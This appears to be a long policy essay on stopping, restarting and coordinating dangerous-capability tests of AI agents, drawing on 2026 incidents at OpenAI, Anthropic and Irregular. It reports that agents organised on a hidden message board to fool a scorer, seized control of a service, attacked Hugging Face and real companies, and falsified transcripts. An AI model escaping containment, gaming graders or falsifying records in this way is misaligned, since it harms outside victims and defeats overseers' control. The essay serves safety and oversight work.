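| About 26 May | An internal team saw an agent using the message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | Training and testing continued |
| 27 June | Responders traced a security alert to agents in a cyber evaluation that were using the board | On-call staff advised that the run need not stop |
| 5 July | After an outage late on 4 July, responders found that agents had taken administrator control of the service | They took it offline, revoked the agents' credentials and began repairs |
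| 7 July | The leaders of the response did not know about the board or its significance | Cyber evaluations resumed on the rebuilt service |
| 17 July | Hugging Face had announced a breach the day before | OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
| 19–20 July | A new alert led responders to evidence linking the agents to the breach | They stopped the evaluation and told Hugging Face |

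The team that saw the board in late May had a warning more than six weeks before the attack. On 27 June, responders traced an alert to the same board. But the leaders handling the incident on 5 July, eight days later, were unaware of it, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The information was spread across different people, and those deciding whether to restart had too little of it.

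The clearest chance to stop came on 27 June, two weeks before the attack. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) drew attention to the on-call staff's decision that day to let the run continue. OpenAI's report does not give their reasons. Perhaps strange network activity seemed normal in a test of hacking skills, much as the *Deepwater Horizon* crew had an explanation for their pressure reading. Using the costs in the earlier example, the staff would have needed to be at least 99.75% sure that the activity was harmless to justify continuing. The risk was harder to judge at the time, because nobody had seen agents organise themselves on this scale before. OpenAI concedes that, with hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

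The repair of 5–6 July closed the route the agents had used to take control of the service. It also wiped the message board, the most visible sign of the wider problem. Evaluations resumed on 7 July, and by the next day agents had reached the internet again and started a new board.

The attack on Hugging Face lasted from 11 to 13 July. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that roughly 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of the agents took part in the attack. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, investigated with a member of Redwood Research's staff. Many runs ended on 12 July, for reasons METR couldn't determine, and activity then fell. OpenAI didn't discover the attack until a week after it ended, so nobody can have stopped those runs in response to it.

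Stopping the evaluation in June would have lost little useful measurement. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the evaluation's 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks discussed on the board came from those 198. METR concluded that the attack grew out of efforts to understand and fool the automated scorer. Many of the agents had given up on the intended task and were looking for a way to cheat.

METR's work covered the agents' behaviour in detail but did not cover OpenAI's investigation or its plans to prevent a repeat. The account of what staff knew and decided therefore relies mainly on OpenAI's statements, although much of it is unflattering to the company.

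OpenAI took more than a week to stop everything after it understood what had happened. Staff halted the evaluation on 20 July, and by 23 July they believed they had shut down everything involving the family of models responsible, but on 29 July they found and shut down another version. A stop command has to reach every copy of a model, and OpenAI is now building tools to halt evaluations across the company by type of agent or task. Cutting off one machine may also not be enough if an agent can reach several connected services. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* reports that participants at a NIST workshop in May warned about such agents and discussed revoking their credentials as well.

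California sued OpenAI in November 2026. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, Attorney General Rob Bonta alleges that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control", and that the company's culture puts growth and rapid development ahead of safety. ITPro quoted no direct reply from OpenAI, but reported that the company then announced agreements with four outside evaluators, including METR and Apollo Research. OpenAI said that independent assessments could give the public a clearer view of how laboratories manage risk. Outside evaluators might have recognised the significance of the message board sooner if someone had told them about it.

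### What must be true before a restart

On 16 October 2026, three US agencies published ten voluntary practices for handling incidents when organisations train or test AI agents. They were NIST, the National Security Agency and CISA, the civilian cyber security agency. The document uses the term "super intelligence" because a recent executive order tells federal agencies to write that instead of "artificial intelligence", as ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* explains. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* gives a detailed summary. Before agents run again after an incident, the agencies want an organisation to have done the following:

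- It has preserved the model, its test environment and the logs, including actions that the controls refused, as far as investigators need them.
- People have verified the key facts, with cross-checks by AI models from a different family.
- Staff have looked for the same behaviour in similar agents.
- Staff have revoked any credentials that the agents obtained, and rebuilt the affected systems from versions known to be clean.
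- Staff have confirmed that the monitors, logs, network limits and shutdown commands all work.
- The organisation has checked that its strengthened controls would have caught the incident, for example by replaying it.
- Senior leaders are satisfied with the remaining risk, and someone has documented the decision.

OpenAI had done some of this by 7 July. It had preserved the damaged service's storage, revoked credentials, rebuilt the service and reported the flaw to the software's developer. But the leaders restarted the run without understanding how the agents were communicating. A search for similar behaviour in other runs might have led them to the team that had seen the board in May. The agencies wrote their list after the incident, so it's not surprising that the list fits what happened.

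On 25 February 1983, the automatic shutdown system failed at the Salem nuclear plant in New Jersey, and operators shut the reactor down by hand. Investigators discovered that the same system had failed three days earlier. Nobody had noticed the earlier failure because an operator had pressed the manual shutdown button at almost the same moment, and the plant had restarted. The US nuclear regulator afterwards told plants to systematically review every unplanned shutdown before restarting. For an AI test, this means checking what stopped the run as well as confirming that it stopped.

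Preserving evidence can conflict with stopping quickly, because wiping a machine is a fast way to get rid of an agent. It's better to cut the machine's connections, then freeze and copy it. The records also have to be out of the agent's reach. METR found that agents had falsified small parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed changed the logs its monitors and graders ultimately see. The two findings may concern different records, but an investigator would need to know which version of a record they were reading.

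Sign-off by senior leaders gives limited protection, because the people with the authority to accept a risk are also the most eager for the work to continue. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* partly addresses this in decisions about deploying models. An internal group of safety leaders recommends safeguards, the company's leadership accepts or rejects the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decision. In August 2026 OpenAI was still clarifying who may approve a restart after an incident. Requiring the safety officer to state in writing whether they agree would be a sensible addition, because leaders could then overrule the officer only on the record.

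Leaders can also judge only the information they receive, so before a restart the approver should ask every team that uses the same systems whether it has seen anything odd. Asking might have changed OpenAI's decision on 7 July and would have taken a few hours at most.

OpenAI's later restart was more gradual. After the attack, it paused research runs in which its most advanced models could execute code or use tools with possible internet access. It then restored a more limited way to execute code and reviewed each workload separately. It gave safety and alignment work priority in the move to more secure environments. OpenAI kept its largest planned training run on hold while it used smaller ones to check the model's behaviour and its own safeguards. Restarting in stages limits the damage if the diagnosis is wrong. A small run may still miss a problem that appears only at scale, such as agents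 communicating through a message board, since a single agent has little use for one.

Restarting training needs extra care because training rewards whatever behaviour scored well. The agencies recommend "training-safe recovery", which means avoiding repairs that reinforce the unwanted behaviour or teach the model to hide it.

### Near misses and drills

The agencies define a control incident as one in which an agent, without instruction, takes significant actions that compromise the limits on its task or human oversight of it. A near miss falls short of an incident but presents a foreseeable or imminent risk of one. By this definition, the forbidden internet access that OpenAI's staff saw in May was probably already an incident, although it had harmed nobody outside the company. The agencies ask organisations to share both voluntarily with NIST and the National Security Agency.

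Aviation shows why sharing reports of near misses is useful. In December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain near Washington, killing all 92 people on board, after the crew misunderstood a clearance and descended too early. About six weeks before, a United Airlines crew had nearly made the same mistake on the same approach. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning never reached TWA. In 1976 the US government set up a national system for reporting near misses, which now receives roughly 100,000 reports a year. NASA, rather than the aviation regulator, runs the system and removes names from the reports. Pilots who promptly report an unintentional violation can usually avoid a penalty.

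AI organisations don't have comparable protection. Bonta's case against OpenAI relies partly on a count of incidents, and a company that expects a lawsuit may hesitate to record the next one. METR has called for companies to log such incidents systematically and investigate the worst in depth, ideally with independent researchers, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. But METR admitted that its report on OpenAI could discourage other companies from inviting investigators in.

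The published incidents suggest that many near misses go unreported. In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an executive at a security company counted roughly 30 cases that four laboratories had disclosed between July and October, and estimated the true number at more than 80. About half of the disclosed cases had reached an outside party. In most industries, near misses greatly outnumber accidents that affect other people, so such a high share probably means that laboratories are failing to notice or publish the milder cases. A manager should therefore be wary of taking a low number of reports as good news.

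Drills let a team practise stopping a run before it has to. SecurityWeek reported that more than 50 experts from government and industry took part in an AI incident exercise CISA held in 2024. That exercise focused on incidents that threaten an AI system or the systems connected to it, whereas the October practices deal mainly with incidents that agents themselves cause.

The best evidence for drills comes from other kinds of emergency. Draycott and colleagues (2008) studied a Bristol hospital where staff used a mannequin to practise for shoulder dystocia, a rare emergency in which a baby's shoulder gets stuck during birth. Among babies born with this complication, injuries fell from 9.3% before the training to 2.3% afterwards. The study compared two periods at one hospital, so other changes may have contributed. Still, the fall was large, and shoulder dystocia resembles an AI incident in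 that staff seldom face it and have only minutes to respond.

A useful drill for an AI team would run harmless agents in a disconnected sandbox, with one extra copy that the responder doesn't know about. The most junior person present would call the stop without warning. The safety officer would then record how long the last agent took to halt, whether anyone found the extra copy, whether the transcripts survived, and whether anyone asked the junior person for permission or an explanation before acting.

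## When several organisations share one test

Permits, monitors and stop commands are easiest to arrange when everyone works for the same employer. But many dangerous-capability tests involve several organisations, and some of the failures of 2026 happened where one organisation's work met another's.

### Four parties and the duties between them

A shared test can have up to four parties. The developer owns the model and decides which safeguards to remove. It usually keeps the model on its own servers, so the others use the model by sending requests to those servers. A contractor builds the test environment, including its simulated companies and machines. An evaluator launches the runs and interprets the results. A fourth party, such as a cloud provider, may own the network.

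One organisation often has several of these roles. AISI built and ran its own test in July 2026, and the developers supplied the models. When Anthropic tests its own models in a contractor's environment, it is both developer and evaluator.

Each party sees a different part of the test. The developer can read what the model writes, but may not be able to tell whether a machine the model describes is simulated or real. The contractor can find that out from the network, but may never have read the prompt. Four duties can easily fall between them:

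| Duty | Who could do it | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Checking isolation | Contractor, network owner, evaluator | The developer assumes the contractor closed the connection, and the contractor assumes the developer wanted it open |
| Reading transcripts | Developer, evaluator, contractor | Each assumes another is reading them, or confidentiality rules keep them from the one who would notice |
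| Stopping | All four | The developer can cut off the model, but programs it has already started keep running on the contractor's machines |
| Telling victims | Whoever identifies them first | Each party waits for another to make an awkward call |

Game theorists call this kind of problem the volunteer's dilemma, which the sociologist Andreas Diekmann described in 1985. Suppose that n parties could each do a job at a cost of C, and that all of them gain B, which is larger than C, if at least one does it. They decide separately. In the equilibrium where all of them behave alike, each leaves the job to the others just often enough that acting and waiting are equally attractive. The probability that nobody does the job is then

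(C/B)^(n/(n−1)).

In the model, if the cost of doing a job is a tenth of the benefit, two parties both neglect it 1% of the time, and four parties all neglect it 4.6% of the time. A single party always does the job, because it knows that nobody else will. Real companies can talk to each other, so the model exaggerates the problem, but it shows why adding capable partners can make a check less likely to happen. The remedy is to make one named party responsible for each duty.

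### Anthropic and Irregular

Irregular is a security company in Tel Aviv that builds test environments for AI developers. It has about 35 staff, according to Antena 3's *Un mic startup israelian, în centrul incidentelor*, which relays a report by CNBC. Anthropic used Irregular's environments for capture-the-flag challenges. On 30 July 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* disclosed that models had left three of these challenges and broken into the systems of three real organisations.

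In each case, Anthropic told the model in its prompt that it was in a simulation without internet access, but the machines were connected to the live internet. Anthropic attributed this to a misunderstanding with its partner but did not explain what each side had understood. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* calls the access unintentional, but adds that realistic tests sometimes need controlled internet access. A contractor that supplies both kinds of environment could easily supply the wrong one, though neither company has confirmed that this happened.

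Anthropic found the three incidents by reviewing 141,006 runs. Six runs were involved:

- In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose web address matched the name of the fictional target. It took passwords and reached a database containing several hundred rows of live data.
- In one run, Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public registry. The package was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company, and the model used credentials from it to get into more of that company's systems.
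- In one run, an unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped after concluding that the company was real and had nothing to do with the test.

Each run involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work, so a responder would have had time to step in. Anthropic acknowledged that checking every route to the internet beforehand and monitoring the logs live would have helped, and that both companies could have reviewed transcripts or network logs more thoroughly. Neither company did so in time, and the malicious package came down only because the registry's security software removed it. The registry did not know about the test, and neither did the outsider whose safeguard worked in AISI's incident.

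The misunderstanding went unnoticed for months. The sequence below combines the accounts of Anthropic, Irregular and OpenAI (2026), which was another of Irregular's customers.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| January | A model attacks real systems from an Irregular environment, and nobody notices until August |
| April | The earliest of the three incidents that Anthropic disclosed in July |
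| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its own models' attack on Hugging Face |
| 23 July | Prompted by this, Anthropic starts searching its transcripts and halts all its cyber evaluations the same day |
| 24 July | Anthropic identifies the three incidents |
| 27 July | Anthropic notifies Irregular and the three affected organisations |
| 29 July | Irregular tells OpenAI that its models were involved in an incident too |
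| 30 July | Anthropic publishes its account |
| 14 August | Irregular publishes its account |

Anthropic stopped its own tests quickly, on 23 July, but the halt did not apply to anyone else. Irregular heard four days later, and OpenAI two days after that. Any other customer using the same environment could have kept running tests before then, although there is no public evidence that one did. OpenAI's disclosure about Hugging Face had prompted the search that eventually revealed a separate OpenAI incident.

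The victims also had to wait, because Anthropic identified the incidents on a Friday and sent the notices on the Monday. Neither of the two organisations it had reached by 30 July had detected the intrusion, so neither had reason to change its passwords until it was notified.

In April, Anthropic had begun a company-wide effort to harden its own security and moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. Anthropic later admitted that this effort had missed evaluations, especially third-party ones. Its engineers were strengthening the systems they owned, and a partner's open connection was not on anyone's list of things to secure.

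### The September follow-up

In September Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident, which brought the total to seven runs. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into third-party systems in January, three months before the earliest case in the July account. Anthropic's first search had missed a set of transcripts from runs with internet access. Staff found those transcripts, and the incident in them, in August while gathering material for METR, an outside organisation that was preparing to investigate.

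In this fourth case, the model attacked real systems after it was unable to abort its task. This suggests an easy precaution for shared tests, which is to give the agent a way to return a broken task to a named person. Otherwise, an agent that tries to stop may have no option but to continue.

Anthropic also withdrew part of its July explanation. It had described the incidents as closer to operational failures than to problems with the models' behaviour, largely because the models kept writing that everything was simulated. After further experiments, it concluded that the models had interpreted the evidence in a biased way and acted recklessly. It also reported that Opus 4.7 had downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records, which is more serious than the July account suggested. Anthropic still believes that none of this would have happened if the environments had been sealed as intended.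 Both explanations can be true, and Anthropic and Irregular have just as much to fix in the environments even if the models also acted recklessly.

METR's agreement with Anthropic gives METR transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and lets employees share confidential information with it. The investigation was initially to last eight weeks and could be extended if both sides agreed. METR published another report on Anthropic in November, but The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* notes that it was separate from the investigation of the hacking incidents. METR does not appear to have published any findings from the incident investigation by early November.

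### Irregular's account and its other customers

Irregular's account focuses on the challenge in which a fictional company's name clashed with that of a real website. Irregular's engineers believed the name matched nothing real, and the usual background check had not revealed the little-known site. Models from several customers then attacked it. Each developer could see only its own model's attacks, so only Irregular could have identified them all.

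Irregular describes a workload that left little time for careful supervision. A typical evaluation involves thousands of simulations, with results due in 48 to 72 hours. Irregular says incidents occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 of its advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps. Reading 10,000 transcripts at ten minutes each would take about 1,670 hours. To finish in 72 hours, 23 of the company's roughly 35 people would have to read without a break, and they would find perhaps one incident. Software therefore has to do most of the reading, but Irregular points out that ordinary security monitors flag nearly everything in a hacking test.

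Irregular and Anthropic give conflicting accounts of how many scenarios were involved. Irregular attributes the problem to a single evaluation scenario and argues that its customers' disclosures "are not materially separate incidents". Anthropic says that each of its first three incidents involved a different fictional scenario. The companies may mean different things by "scenario", but a customer deciding which old tests to recheck would need to know which account is right.

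The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem* quotes several security experts who found Irregular's account inadequate. Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, noted that it gives no dates, no named owners for the fixes and no criteria for outsiders to verify them. He also found three incompatible explanations for the name clash: a failed check, a website too obscure to find, and the chance that someone registers a matching name after the test is designed. Rechecking names before each run, one of Irregular's proposed fixes, directly addresses only the last. Irregular says it ensured that the affected parties were notified, but doesn't say who told them or when.

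Irregular's other customers vary in what they have confirmed. OpenAI says its model, which attacked the real website with the matching name, also found credentials and used them to operate the site. Irregular had found no effect beyond that site's own data, but its audit was not finished.

Martin (2026), in *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*, reported in early August that Meta had confirmed Irregular's involvement in an incident with one of Meta's models. Meta said it had learned of the case from Irregular and promised a full retrospective once it had established the facts. The AI Incident Database, which collects reports of harm from AI, lists the model as reportedly Muse Spark 1.1, but Meta had not confirmed this.

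Google's case was the last to become public, in September. *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Irregular had told all four developers about the problem in late July and regarded it as one issue. But Anthropic says that, in its own case, it was the one to tell Irregular.

When Martin asked in August whether any other clients were affected, Irregular declined to say. Developers and outsiders therefore had to wait until each company chose to disclose. One mistake by a shared contractor affects several developers, but the contractor could warn them all just as quickly if its contracts required it.

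### How Anthropic now binds its partners

The practices that Anthropic asked its partners to adopt in August apply in full whenever a partner runs cyber tests with its own sandbox, agents or evaluation software. Anthropic has resumed external tests on this basis. It is also preparing companion practices for partners who have access to Mythos 5 without the cyber safeguards. In September it described the August practices more firmly, as requirements.

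The August document does not specify who checks compliance, what evidence a partner has to provide, or what happens to a partner that breaks the rules. A monitor that detects a run leaving its scope has to alert "a human", but that person could work for either company. In July, Anthropic promised more rigorous assurance work with its vendors, which might include inspections. Without inspections, Anthropic is relying on its partners' word about a kind of environment that both it and they have misjudged before.

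In August, OpenAI announced a review of its own arrangements that would cover how it agrees on scope with testers, what it expects of them on isolation, passwords and monitoring, and how everyone reports incidents. These are the right subjects, but agreeing on expectations doesn't settle who checks that they are met.

### One coordinator on a building site

Construction companies have dealt with this problem for much longer. A building site may have dozens of employers, and one firm's open trench can kill another firm's worker. Britain's Construction (Design and Management) Regulations 2015 (CDM) require a client to appoint two coordinators, in advance and in writing, if a project will involve more than one contractor. A principal designer coordinates safety during planning, and a principal contractor does so during the building work. The other contractors must follow the principal contractor's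 safety directions.

Two features of CDM would transfer well to AI tests. If a commercial client fails to make the appointments, it must carry out the duties itself, so every project has a coordinator. A client that does appoint someone must still take reasonable steps to make sure they do the job. In an AI test, the developer resembles the client, because the test assesses its product and cannot start until the developer provides the model.

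The previous rules, from 2007, gave the planning role to a separate "CDM co-ordinator". HSE dropped this role in 2015, partly because clients often appointed the co-ordinator too late and the co-ordinator was poorly integrated into the project team. The replacement, the principal designer, must be a designer with control over the planning stage. An AI test likewise needs a coordinator who can change the sandbox or end a run, because someone who only collects forms would probably fail in the same way as the CDM co-ordinator.

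American regulators mostly work out responsibility afterwards. Under a 1999 policy, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration can penalise several employers for the same hazard: the one that created it, the one whose workers it endangered, the one responsible for correcting it, and the one with general control of the site. The controlling employer must take reasonable care to find and prevent violations, but doesn't have to inspect as often as it would for its own staff. By analogy, Irregular created the hazard by leaving the connection open. Anthropic had considerable control, since it could halt the tests and set conditions for access to its models.

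The analogy has limits. Most of the people at risk on a building site work there and can see the crane, whereas the victims of an escaped AI agent would be strangers who never agreed to take part in the test. It is also hard to tell how much the construction rules have helped. Deaths in British construction have fallen a long way since the first CDM rules took effect in 1995, but they have fallen in other industries too. Still, appointing a coordinator costs very little, and the American policy is a useful reminder that the appointment shouldn't excuse everyone else from responsibility.

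### Clauses for an evaluation contract

The draft clauses below are for a test in which the developer, contractor and evaluator are separate organisations. The time limits are examples, and lawyers would need to adapt the wording to the country's law.

| Subject | Clause |
|---|---|
| Coordinator | The evaluator coordinates safety. If the parties have named nobody, the developer does so. |
| Setup | One document lists the scope, every open connection and every safeguard that is off. The prompt must match it. All parties sign it, and any change suspends the test until they sign again. |
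| Isolation | The contractor seals the sandbox. The coordinator tests it from inside before each batch and sends the results to the developer. |
| Names | On the day of each batch, the contractor checks that no fictional name matches a real organisation or web address. |
| Watching | The evaluator runs a live monitor and names a responder for every hour of the test. The developer receives a copy of each alert. |
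| Transcripts | Within a week, the evaluator reviews every flagged transcript and a random sample of the rest. It keeps all of them for two years. |
| Stopping | Any party may stop the test. Within 15 minutes, the developer cuts off the model, the evaluator ends the runs and the contractor disconnects the machines. |
| Restarting | The coordinator may restart the test only after every party has agreed in writing. |
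| Other customers | If a fault could affect other customers, the contractor suspends their tests at once and tells them why within 24 hours. |
| Victims | The coordinator tells affected outsiders within 24 hours of identifying them. If it fails to, the developer tells them. |
| Compliance | The developer, or an outside assessor that all parties accept, may inspect the environment without notice and plant faults in it. |
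| Secrecy | No confidentiality term prevents a party from warning a victim, another customer or an official investigator. |

If the developer runs the test itself, as Anthropic did, it becomes the coordinator. The setup clause is the most likely to have prevented the Irregular incidents, because someone would have had to write down whether the internet connection was open. Anthropic's prompt contradicted Irregular's network settings, and nobody had compared the two.

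The clause on other customers would have shortened the delays in July. If Anthropic had told Irregular about its halt on 23 July, Irregular would have had to suspend its other customers' tests that day and tell OpenAI by 24 July, but OpenAI did not hear until 29 July. Irregular would not have needed to reveal which customer found the fault.

Prompt notice can also start a victim's own deadline for telling regulators. Under European data protection law, an organisation that suffers a personal data breach generally has 72 hours from becoming aware of it to tell the regulator. A victim that hasn't detected the intrusion can't report it until someone tells them. The Record noted that neither Irregular nor its customers had said publicly whether they had informed regulators themselves.

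The contract should also settle who pays when a test is stopped. A contractor with 72 hours to deliver its results will hesitate to lose six hours to a false alarm, particularly if the developer might hire someone else next time. The developer should pay for time lost to any stop made in good faith, and extend the deadline. Otherwise the contractor would have the right to stop a test but would seldom use it.

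### Independence and the off switch

Several of these clauses give the developer more power over the test, which is awkward when the evaluator is meant to be independent. A developer that watches a test live can learn the tasks and train future models on them. It might also stop a test that is going badly for its product and call this a safety measure. An evaluator may reasonably ask the developer not to watch, or even not to keep the transcripts.

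The developer may nevertheless be the only organisation that is certain to be able to stop the model. If an agent has disabled the sandbox's controls or copied its tools to another machine, the evaluator may be unable to stop it, but the developer can, because the agent needs the developer's servers to choose its actions. The developer also needs to know about dangerous behaviour so that it can look for it in its other tests. AISI discovered its incident on 28 July, but OpenAI did not hear until 3 August that one of its models was involved.

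A workable compromise is to let the developer stop a test at any time but require it to give a written reason for each stop. The developer's security staff, not the team that trains or sells the model, would receive alerts with just enough detail to judge the danger. The developer could still abuse its power to stop tests, but not secretly, because the evaluator could publish the number of stops and the reasons given.

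Outside evaluators' access ranges from querying a model as a customer would to "white-box" access, which lets them examine its internal workings. More access helps them find problems but also gives thieves another target. METR disclosed that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models in 2026 and later probed its systems. It believes neither incident exposed sensitive information.

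### Assessors inside the laboratory

In October 2026, Anthropic began giving a team from METR, an outside evaluator, employee-like access (*An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). According to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, a Reuters report, six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or the model's architecture.

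Anthropic is developing three tiers of access for evaluators. Those in the first tier, which includes the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio, do narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those in the second receive more information and can publish without approval, though Anthropic may redact parts and the evaluators may publicly challenge the redactions. Those in the third, which includes METR, have similar publication rights and employee-like access. Anthropic is also working with Accenture and has held early talks with Hugging Face, which OpenAI's agents had attacked in July.

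The right to publish has already proved hard to use. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how far AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors. METR could still tell readers about the redactions and describe what was missing.

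By contrast, Anthropic redacted nothing from an earlier review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), even though the terms let it veto publication altogether. The reviewers relied solely on Anthropic's own risk report, so they probably had fewer secrets to reveal. Assessors with better access will face redactions more often, and a report without any may simply mean that the assessor saw little.

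Anthropic wants evaluators to hold no equity in the company and not to depend on it. METR comes close to this standard. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports that METR is funded by donations and accepts no payment for its evaluations, but that AI companies give it free access to models. METR needs that access to do its work, and the company being assessed can choose another assessor next time. CNA reported that experts had raised this concern about Anthropic and OpenAI, and that both companies had earlier sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish.

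The terms CNA describes concern what assessors may see and publish. An assessor who noticed a dangerous run would presumably have to ask an Anthropic employee to stop it. Giving the METR team a stop command would be a modest extension of these terms, since everyone working on a test should have one anyway. Requiring the team to approve restarts as well would be unwise, because it would then share responsibility for the decisions it is there to judge.

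Embedded assessors could also help with the unanswered question of who checks Anthropic's partners. They could compare a contractor's sandbox results with the prompts Anthropic is using, which nobody did before the Irregular incidents. To do this properly, they would need access to the contractor's systems as well as Anthropic's, and the contractor would have to agree to that before the first run.

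## Handling dangerous chemical, biological and nuclear knowledge

In a test on chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, the danger is usually the information in the model's answers. A chatbot with no tools or internet connection can still give its operator a weapon recipe, and the operator can remember it, photograph the screen or mention it to a friend. Isolating the model doesn't stop people from sharing what they read, or secure the transcripts they store. Isolation is more effective in a cyber test, where the main danger is what an agent does and staff can contain most of it by cutting the agent off.

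Extra observers usually make a cyber test safer, but in a chemical, biological or nuclear test, each additional person who reads the answers could leak them, including the safety officer and any responder who opens an alert. The team also has to count people who could read the answers but haven't. Under American rules on dangerous pathogens, anyone with "the ability to gain possession" of a physical sample has access to it, according to *Restricting access to select agents and toxins; security risk assessments* in eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations. By that standard, an administrator with the password to a transcript folder has access to every answer in it.

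### The path of one dangerous answer

Suppose a laboratory tests whether a new model can help with a difficult step in making a pathogen. AI organisations have published little about what happens to the model's answers afterwards, so most of the process described below is inferred.

The questions can be sensitive too, because a precise question reveals which step is hard. A subject expert should write each question and the approver should agree to it. The operator needs to understand the software but not the biology. With a fixed list of questions, the operator can launch the runs from an encrypted file and see only run numbers and error messages. This isn't possible when someone questions the model by hand, since each question depends on the last answer. In those sessions the expert should also be the operator, so that one fewer person sees the sensitive material.

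Once the model has answered, access is need-to-know, so people may read material only if their job requires it, however senior or trusted they are. AISI's named membership lists work this way. The run supervisor, for example, needs to know that a run produced an alarming answer, but not what the answer was. Software can do the first sort, setting aside refusals and obvious nonsense. If the model has no tools, the safety officer can monitor the access records and the people in the room without reading the answers.

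Graders have to read closely, because wrong answers can be convincing. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* reports that Joe Torres, who helped lead the laboratory trial described below, said the models in it often gave plausible but wrong answers. Even an expert may struggle to spot the errors. The same article describes the Virology Capabilities Test, which has 322 questions about fixing failed experiments. About three dozen leading experts averaged 22% on portions of it, while the latest models scored 55% to 61% without human help. Marking an answer is easier than producing one, especially with an agreed solution to compare it with, but a laboratory with one grader per subject should still expect mistakes.

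The laboratory can also split a question among several experts. Suppose an answer has four steps, and each grader has a 1 in 1,000 chance of leaking what they read. If four graders all see the whole answer, the chance that it leaks is about 0.4%. If each sees only one step, the whole answer gets out only if all four leak. However, steps that are each sound may not work together, so someone has to read the full answer, and with one such reader the chance of a full leak is about 0.1%. A single leaked step could still help someone who already knows the rest.

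Copies of the test transcripts are probably on the developer's servers, in the test team's files and in the backups of both. If another AI model helped with the grading, its provider may have copies too. The team should keep transcripts in a separate encrypted store that logs each time someone opens one. Graders should work inside that store and never paste passages into email or chat. When the developer and the evaluator are different organisations, their contract should cover the copies each of them holds.

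Not everyone who needs the result needs it in detail. The approver and the company's leaders need only a conclusion, such as "expert-level help on two of five steps". The staff who build the safeguards need the prompts that got through so they can block them, but they often don't need the model's full answers.

Deciding when to delete the answer is harder. Anthropic found its January 2026 hacking incident in old transcripts that August, so a rule to delete everything after six months would have destroyed the evidence. But those transcripts recorded an agent's actions on real systems, and there are no actions to reconstruct if the model only answered questions. A reasonable policy would be to keep the score, the grader's reasons and a redacted copy, and to delete the full answer once nobody disputes the grade. Destroying the encryption key doesn't remove photographs of the screen, but it makes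 every encrypted copy unreadable at once, including the backups.

### Classified and export-controlled answers

The US Atomic Energy Act of 1954 restricts most information about the design and manufacture of nuclear weapons until the government declassifies it. The government has long held that this restriction covers even information that people work out for themselves. No court seems to have decided whether it covers an AI model's output.

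Nuclear answers are very awkward to grade. Experts without security clearances can't know which correct answers are secret, and experts with clearances, who do know, may reveal a secret to everyone who sees the grade when they mark an answer as correct.

Anthropic let the government test its models for dangerous nuclear knowledge. Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024) reported that the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the agency responsible for US nuclear weapons, had been red-teaming Claude models since April of that year. Anthropic believed this was the first use of a frontier model in a top-secret environment.

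In August 2025 Anthropic described how it built a classifier with NNSA's help to detect questions about building weapons. After a year of testing by its own staff, NNSA wrote a list of signs that distinguish such questions from ones about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. It wrote the list at a classification level that Anthropic's team was allowed to receive, so the team could build the classifier without having to see the secrets behind the list. Anthropic then ran hundreds of artificial prompts through the classifier and sent the results to NNSA, which checked the labels without having to see any user's conversations.

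Using artificial prompts kept both sides' information safe but weakened the test. The classifier caught 94.8% of the artificial weapons prompts and raised no false alarms. When Anthropic applied it to real conversations, it wrongly flagged some that were only about news from the Middle East. Anthropic acknowledged that real conversations were more complex than the artificial ones.

Anthropic's account covers how the two organisations divided the work but not how they staffed the sessions. It omits how many NNSA employees took part, who could read the transcripts, and what happened to the transcripts afterwards. Some of those details may be classified.

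Export controls also cover many subjects that are not classified. Under US rules, showing controlled technology to a foreign national counts as an export to that person's country, even if both people are in the same US office, and letting them read it on a screen can be enough. Permanent residents don't count as foreign nationals for this purpose, but a grader on a work visa does, and the laboratory may need a licence before that grader opens a transcript. The rules generally exempt published information, which should cover much of what a model has learned. It is less clear whether they exempt an answer that combines published facts into something nobody has published.

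A laboratory should therefore take legal advice before it chooses its graders. Excluding all non-citizens can itself break US law against discrimination in hiring.

### What the industry has published

The most specific industry guidance covers who may learn the results. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI Bio Safety Evaluations* (2025) divides information from biology tests among three audiences:

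| Audience | What they may receive |
|---|---|
| The public | The research question, general methods, participants' expertise, main findings and limitations |
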